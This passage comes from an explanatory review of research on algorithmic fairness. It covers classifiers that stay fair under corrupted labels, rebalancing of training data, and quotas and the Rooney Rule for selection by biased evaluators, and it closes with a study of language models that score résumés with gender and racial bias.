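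The fairness guarantee is much weaker. Under the best fair classifier, the favourably treated members of each group make up some share of the whole population. Let λ be the smallest of these shares. The statistical rate can fall short of the threshold τ by about 8ητ/(λ − 2η). Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the smaller group is a fifth of the population, and half its members get loans, so that λ is 0.1. If the adversary changes one label in a thousand, the guaranteed rate is about 0.73. It falls to 0.44 at one label in two hundred and to zero at one in a hundred.

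Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Celis and colleagues prove that without a minimum such as λ, no algorithm can guarantee both useful accuracy and a statistical rate above 0.5, however few labels the adversary changes. They also prove that any algorithm with a much smaller shortfall must sometimes be far less accurate. But their upper and lower limits on the shortfall differ by a factor of 80 or more, so a better algorithm or a stronger proof may be possible.

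The method performed better in tests than the theorem guarantees. On artificial data with 5% of the labels changed, the 2020 correction for random errors kept its statistical rate near 0.8, but its accuracy dropped from 100% to 80%, while the new method stayed above 99% accuracy. On COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute and 3.5% of the labels changed, the new method reached statistical rates of 0.92 and 0.91 against two different attacks, compared with 0.80 for the unconstrained classifier. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 60%. This time the researchers measured fairness on the true labels. Their two attacks were not the worst possible, so a stronger one might do more damage.

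### Rebalancing the training data

Another approach is to repair the data before training a classifier on them. This helps when the eventual user will not know people's groups or may not take them into account. In *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (2019, published at ICML 2020), Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi replace the original records with artificial ones drawn from a fairer distribution.

They start by reweighting the records. Suppose there are 80 men, 40 of them high earners, and 20 women, 4 of them high earners. That makes 44 high earners and 56 low earners. The method gives high earners of each sex a total weight of 44, so each high-earningman counts 1.1 times and each high-earning woman 11 times. It gives low earners of each sex a total weight of 56. Men and women now carry equal weight, and 44% of each group, by weight, are high earners.

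Next, the method blends these weights with a uniform distribution over every possible combination of attributes. The researchers used an equal blend, a choice they call arbitrary. Blending lets the final distribution produce combinations that no real record contains, but it also adds a lot of noise.

The maximum entropy step then pulls the blend back towards the real data. The user sets a target average for every attribute, such as the original averages for age and education but exactly half women. Among all distributions with those averages, the method finds the one closest to the blend. In that distribution, the probability of each combination of attributes is its probability in the blend multiplied by one factor per attribute. The larger version of COMPAS has about 140 billion possible combinations, far too many to list, but the method needs to find only one number for each yes-or-no attribute.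 It then draws as many artificial records as the user wants.

For each test, Celis and colleagues drew 10,000 records, trained a decision tree on them and evaluated it on real records they had set aside. Group balance in the table is the smaller group's share of the training data divided by the larger group's.

| Dataset and attribute | Group balance | Classifier's statistical rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
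| Adult, gender | 0.49 → 0.99 | 0.36 → 0.96 | 80% → 76% |
| Small COMPAS, gender | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.72 → 0.96 | 66% → 65% |
| Small COMPAS, race | 0.66 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.94 | 66% → 65% |
| Large COMPAS, gender | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.73 → 0.85 | 65% → 63% |
| Large COMPAS, race | 0.06 → 0.99 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 66% → 63% |

The gains in fairness are large, and on COMPAS they come with little loss of accuracy. On Adult the classifier is again about as accurate as one that always predicts "no". An older reweighting method reached a statistical rate of 0.85 on Adult with 78% accuracy, and on small COMPAS it nearly matched the new method. But it did not balance the groups, and its accuracy fell to 41% on large COMPAS with race. A rival method that also learns a whole distribution took 62 seconds on Adult, compared with 10 for the new method, and could not handle large COMPAS.

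The measured results are again better than the theory guarantees. For the small version of COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, the proof guarantees a statistical rate of 0.85 in the artificial data, and the measured rate was 0.98. For Adult, the proof guarantees only 0.23, but the measured rate was 0.97 or more.

The researchers mention privacy as a further benefit, since an organisation could release artificial records instead of real ones. But half of the blend consists of real records with new weights, so in a large dataset many of the "artificial" people may be exact copies of real ones.

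As with the relevance scores in the image search, some of the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real, because the labels in the test records may be biased.

### Work on generative models

A generative model learns a distribution and produces new examples from it. The maximum entropy method is broadly a generative model, and it addresses bias directly, but it produces rows of a table rather than text or images. Vishnoi has also worked on the kinds of models that generate images, but that work focuses on how to train them.

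A generative adversarial network trains two programs against each other: one produces examples, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. Training can cycle without converging, or leave the first program producing only a few kinds of example. Keswani, Mangoubi, Sachdeva and Vishnoi designed a training method and proved that it converges. A generator that covers more of its data might also represent small groups better, but the method places no constraints on how groups are represented.

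Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. In work unrelated to social bias, Mangoubi, He and Vishnoi made these models more efficient in 2025 for data on symmetric manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere or the set of all rotations of an object.

Also in 2025, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi published a mathematical framework for dividing work between people and generative AI. It splits each skill into deciding what to do and doing it. They used it to study when a person and an AI tool succeed together at a job that either would probably fail alone. One result helps explain why AI assistance can raise the output of less skilled workers most. That matters for who gains from the technology, but the framework does not constrain what a generative model produces or how it portrays any group.

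## Selection when the scores are biased

When an evaluator underrates one group, a fairness constraint can improve the overall selection by bringing in people who are better than those they replace. Much of Vishnoi's work since 2020 is about when this happens.

### Observed and latent utility

The starting point is the model in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), which distinguishes a candidate's latent utility (what the person would really contribute) from their observed utility (the evaluator's estimate). The two are equal for one group, but for the other, observed utility is latent utility multiplied by a bias parameter β between 0 and 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1, which is equivalent. The evaluator then picks the candidates with the highest observed utility, perhaps without intending to discriminate.

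Suppose an employer chooses three of six applicants. The men score 90, 80 and 60, and the women score 50, 35 and 25. If β is 0.5, the women's latent utilities are 100, 70 and 50.

| Women required | Total if the scores are right | True total if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 230 | 230 |
| at least 1 | 220 | 270 |
| at least 2 | 175 | 260 |
| 3 | 110 | 220 |

Requiring one woman lowers the value of the selection by 10 points if the scores are right. If β is 0.5, it raises the value by 40 and produces the best possible selection. The employer sees the same six scores in both cases, so they can't tell from the scores alone which column applies. Requiring one woman raises the value whenever β is below 0.83, because the best woman's true value is then higher than that of the man who scored 60. Requiring two is best only when β is below 0.44.

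### When the Rooney Rule helps

The Rooney Rule is named after a protocol that America's National Football League adopted in 2002, which requires a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. Critics object that the strongest candidates may all come from the majority group despite the bias, especially if few minority candidates applied.

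Kleinberg and Raghavan address this dispute by calculating when the rule raises the shortlist's expected value. They assume that both groups draw their latent utilities from the same power law, in which a few people have far higher values than the rest, as with scientists' citation counts. The chance that a candidate's value exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), so a smaller δ makes very high values more likely. For two finalists and a large pool, they derive an exact condition for the rule to raise the expected value, which depends on β, δ and the relative size of the two groups.

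With δ equal to 1 and groups of equal size, their formula puts the break-even point at a β of about 0.54. If the minority group is half the size of the majority, β has to be below about 0.35 for the rule to help. If it is a quarter of the size or smaller, the rule never raises the expected value, even when the evaluator ignores the minority group completely, because the best minority candidate is then, on average, no better than the second-best majority candidate. The critics are therefore right in some cases, even when bias is severe. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

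### Choosing bounds for a ranking

In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) studied which bounds to impose on a ranking, since fast algorithms for satisfying bounds at every depth already existed. They proved that for any set of latent utilities, there are bounds that lead a biased evaluator to a ranking with the highest possible true value, no matter how strong the bias is.

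This works because multiplying every woman's value by the same β leaves the order among the women intact. The evaluator is wrong only about how many places each group should have at each depth of the ranking. In the example, the true order is woman, man, man, so the right bound requires a woman in first place. But finding that bound requires knowing the hidden values.

A second theorem avoids this by assuming that both groups have the same distribution. A person's group then carries no information about their true rank, so members of the two groups are randomly mixed in the true ranking. For any continuous distribution, a group with 30% of the candidates will on average hold 30% of the top k places. With two groups of 500, the top 100 should contain about 50 people from each, and by the theorem the chance that 30 or fewer come from the disadvantaged group is below 0.04%.

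The natural policy is to reserve places at every depth of the ranking in proportion to each group's share of the candidates. Celis and her co-authors prove that, when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this recovers almost all the lost value in long lists without requiring an estimate of β. If 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 jobs and β is 0.75, the hundredth-best man scores about 0.8. No woman's observed utility can exceed 0.75, so the employer hires only men, with a total value of about 90. Reserving half the places for women raises the total to 94.9, and the best possible total is just under 95.

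An employer who knew β could instead divide the women's scores by it. But estimates of β may be poor, and an openly prejudiced interviewer can give scores so low that no fixed correction would make them accurate. Reserved places still work if the interviewer ranks the women sensibly among themselves.

The researchers tested the policy on the scores of 384,977 candidates in the 2009 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They treated the scores as latent utilities and fitted distributions to the men's and women's scores. They then drew 1,000 candidates at a time and ranked 100 of them after multiplying the women's scores by 1/4, 1/2 or 1 (no bias). With well-chosen bounds, the ranking's true value came close to the maximum. Bounds up to the women's share of the pool generally raised it, and moderate bounds lowered it only slightly when there was no bias.

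Results were similar for scientists' total citations. The researchers took these from Semantic Scholar, a database of about 47 million papers, and guessed gender from first names. Citations are much more unequal than exam marks, so the agreement is encouraging. In both tests, though, the researchers added the bias themselves. The tests therefore show how well the remedy works if the model is true, but provide no evidence that real evaluators behave like the model.

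Another test treated the exam scores as biased because girls in India face more obstacles at school. Women made up a quarter of the candidates but would have won only about 10% of 10,000 places on their scores. Celis and colleagues scaled up the women's scores until the two averages matched and treated the results as the true values. Any minimum share of women between 11% and 19.4% then raised the average true value of the admitted students, and 15% raised it most. A proportional quota of 25% would have lowered it. The men's scores were more spread out, so men still held most of the top ranks after the correction. Proportional bounds therefore work only when the two groups match at the top of the range, which equal averages do not ensure.

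### Repeated decisions, overlapping groups and many colleges

Between 2002 and 2006, the share of African-American head coaches in the football league rose from 6% to 22%. This doesn't prove that the rule caused the rise, but the rule's effects could plausibly build up, because a panel that never picks anyone from a group doesn't find out that it was wrong about them.

Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, model a panel that sees the true value of the people it shortlists and adjusts its bias accordingly. Bias falls at a rate of roughly 1 over the length of the shortlist with the rule, and roughly 1 over the number of candidates without it. For a shortlist of 5 from 500 applicants, these rates are about 1/5 and 1/500. Some improvement is certain in the model because the panel may find that it underestimated disadvantaged candidates, but never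 that it overestimated them. In an online experiment, participants chose coloured tiles whose displayed values understated one colour. Those under the rule picked more tiles of that colour than it required, with little loss of value. However, people may be slower to change their beliefs about other people than about tiles, which carry no stereotypes.

Someone who belongs to two disadvantaged groups may face both biases. If each bias halves the score, that person is scored at a quarter of their true value. Requiring a minimum number of women and a minimum number of Black candidates can then produce a shortlist of white women and Black men, with no Black women. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) show that separate minimums recover only part of the value lost to bias in such cases, while minimums for overlapping groups, such as Black women,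 can recover almost all of it.

In 2023 Celis, Amit Kumar, Mehrotra and Vishnoi derived biased scores from an optimisation problem in which the evaluator has limited information and dislikes risk. Differences between groups in either factor can distort the scores, so β no longer has to be assumed. In 2024 Celis, Kumar, Vishnoi and Andrew Xu studied centralised admissions, where several colleges use the same biased score. They found that the disadvantaged group's representation falls roughly in line with β, and that reserving seats at every college in proportion to group size fully restores it.

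### When candidates expect less from success

Bias can also affect selection even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people prepare for an exam according to what they expect to gain from passing. A woman who expects lower pay after graduating has less reason to spend two years studying for the exam.

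In their model, each candidate places a value v on being selected and chooses how much effort to make. Candidates expend this effort whether or not they are selected, so their expected payoff is v times the probability of selection, minus the effort. Values in the disadvantaged group are ρ times those in the other group, with ρ at most 1. The institution selects the candidates with the highest merit, which in the simplest version depends only on effort.

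With many candidates, everyone faces the same threshold t. Those who value a place at t or more put in exactly t, and the rest put in nothing. The threshold settles where the number of people trying equals the number of places:

(1 − α)F₁(t) + αF₂(t) = 1 − c

Here α is the disadvantaged group's share of the candidates, c is the number of places per candidate, and F₁ and F₂ are the shares of each group who value a place below t.

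Suppose two groups are the same size, there is one place for every ten candidates, and the value of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.85 in the other. The threshold is then 0.827, and 17.3% of the first group try and succeed, compared with 2.7% of the second. A 15% difference in the value of success has cut the second group's chances to less than a sixth of the first's. If ρ were 0.8 or lower instead of 0.85, nobody in the second group would try, and meeting the 80% rule would take a ρ of 0.976. The institution is also worse off, because its entrants would have reached 0.9 if the two groups had valued success equally.

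The researchers fitted the model to India's 2024 engineering entrance examination, in which 28.9% of male candidates and 19.4% of female candidates qualified. They obtained a ρ of 0.882. This is best treated as an illustration, because the calculation attributes the whole gap to expectations, and differences in schooling or access to coaching would also lower the estimate.

Colleges could offer more places, or employers could make the careers that follow more attractive to women, for example through flexible hours and affordable childcare. Under the assumed costs, adding places is the cheaper way to reach a statistical rate of up to 0.92, and making the careers more attractive is cheaper above that. Different costs would change this threshold. Colleges could also fill a separate set of places from each group. This equalises the selection rates and gives more members of the second group a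 reason to try, because they now face a lower cutoff.

### When institutions disagree

If two groups had equal latent utility and an evaluator multiplied the second group's scores by 0.85, the selection rates would be the same, 17.3% and 2.7%. We therefore cannot tell from admission figures whether candidates were discouraged or undervalued, although blind marking would help only those who were undervalued.

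Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, add a second institution to the case where one group's scores are undervalued. Every candidate prefers Institution 1, which judges candidates on one attribute. Institution 2 chooses from the remaining candidates, giving weight γ to that attribute and 1 − γ to a second, independent attribute. Their evaluations are identical at γ = 1 and independent at γ = 0. Both institutions shrink the disadvantaged group's scores by a factor of β.

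In this model, a second opinion usually hurts people whom the first institution undervalued. The table uses two groups of equal size, a β of 0.85, and institutions that each have places for a tenth of all candidates.

| | Advantaged group selected | Disadvantaged group selected |
|---|---|---|
| Institution 1 | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Institution 2, γ = 1 | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Institution 2, γ = 0 | 15.6% | 4.4% |
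| Both, γ = 1 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| Both, γ = 0 | 32.9% | 7.1% |

When the institutions agree, Institution 1 takes the advantaged candidates with the highest scores. Institution 2 then chooses from those with the next-highest scores, including many strong candidates from the other group whose scores were lowered by bias. When the institutions judge different things, the advantaged candidates whom Institution 1 rejected get a new score from Institution 2, and the bias favours them again. The statistical rate for both institutions together falls from 0.51 to 0.22.

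Kumar and Vishnoi prove that this ratio never falls as agreement rises, provided bias is moderate and there are places for fewer than half the candidates. With stronger bias, the ratio can fall as agreement rises. At a γ of 0.4, the ratio is 0.33. They calculate that reaching 80% of the ratio under full agreement takes either a γ of 0.64 or a β of 0.911. Greater agreement raises the ratio to about 0.41, while less bias raises it to about 0.55, because the ratio under full agreement also depends on β. Reserving seats in proportion brings the ratio to 1 whatever the values of β and γ.

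### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these results assume that the groups have equal latent utilities. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend this assumption as the first case to understand, and as realistic where true differences are small compared with the bias. But their method for estimating β from past hires depends on it. The method estimates no bias when a group's share of hires matches what random selection would give, so it counts any shortfall as bias, including one caused by unequal schooling or discouraged candidates. To separate these causes from bias, an employer needs other evidence, such as job performance, which it has only for the people it hired.

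In 2020, Emelianov and colleagues proposed a rival account, called implicit variance, in which evaluators are less certain about some groups rather than harsher on them. Observed utility is correct on average for everyone, but the random error is larger for the disadvantaged group. Which group gains depends on how selective the process is. Suppose latent utilities follow the same bell curve in both groups, and the evaluator sees one group's exactly and the other's with a random error that has the same standard deviation as the utilities. A cut-off two of these standard deviations above the average admits 2.3% of the first group and 7.9% of the second, because errors push some candidates with lower latent utility above it. A cut-off one standard deviation below the average admits 84% of the first group and 76% of the second.

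Celis and colleagues report that the constraints Emelianov's group studied also always raise true value in that model. But random errors change the order of candidates within a group, so quotas can't recover the ideal ranking, although they can when every score in the group shrinks by the same factor. If the evaluator already adjusts for uncertainty by moving doubtful scores towards the average, the selection is the best available on the evidence. Any quota that changes it then lowers the expected value, and a second interview would help more.

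The direction of the bias matters even more than its form. These papers mostly assume that β is at most 1, though Kumar and Vishnoi note that their analysis extends to larger values, which represent overestimation. If β were 1.25 in the opening example, the women's latent utilities would be 40, 28 and 20. Requiring one woman would then reduce total latent utility by 20 points, twice the apparent loss.

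This is a practical concern when language models screen job applications. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), whom Celis and colleagues cite, had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower ones. If an employer using such a model assumed that it undervalued women and reserved places for them, the employer would add to the distortion and could exclude some of the Black men the model did undervalue.

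An employer can find the direction of the bias before setting any bound by swapping the names on identical résumés. This test takes little effort, and the employer can repeat it whenever the model changes. It detects only the bias that the model itself adds. If a woman's résumé is thinner because an earlier employer passed her over for promotion, a model that ignores names will still undervalue her.
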